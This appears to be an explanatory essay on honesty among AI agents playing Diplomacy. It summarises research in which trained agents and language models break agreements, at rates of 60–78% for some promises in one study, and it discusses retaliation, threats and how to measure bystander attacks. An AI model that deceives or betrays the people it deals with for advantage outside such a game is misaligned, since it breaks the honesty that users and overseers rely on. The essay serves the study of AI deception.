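Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and then move all at once. Every army and fleet is equally strong, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only with support from other units. Players therefore need allies, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise. The rules also don't fix what a player loses by retaliating, but a unit sent to punish a traitor can't take territory elsewhere.

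In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied programs trained to play Diplomacy. The programs could agree on joint moves but did not use ordinary language. Those that broke their agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them, but the advantage was much smaller when the other programs were inclined to punish whoever broke an agreement. So retaliation can support honesty among AI agents with six rivals each, at least when designers make the agents inclined to retaliate.

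Language models have no such built-in rule. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), they negotiated in plain English and broke 60–78% of their promises to support another power or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often, perhaps because those take less effort to keep. They were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbours, which are the most useful allies early in the game but also the most likely to become enemies later. The main opponents in these games were two small models, so stronger players might behave differently.

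A threat to attack is similar to a promise to join an attack. If models carried out threats only as often as they kept those promises, a neighbour would expect retaliation at most 40% of the time, which is too little to deter the rival in the running example. Models may carry out threats more often than they keep promises, because a power that has just lost a province often wants it back and would attack without having promised to.

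Betrayal rates also can't show how bystanders react to a war. A power fighting on one border has few units left to guard the others, which tempts its other neighbours to attack it too. They might instead attack the aggressor before it grows too strong, or stand by while both sides weaken each other, like the poorest shot in a truel. Each game leaves a record of every message and order, so researchers could count how often, when one power is under attack, another neighbour attacks it the next season. They would have to compare that rate with the rate for equally weak powers at peace, to tell whether the war or the weakness had prompted the second attack.
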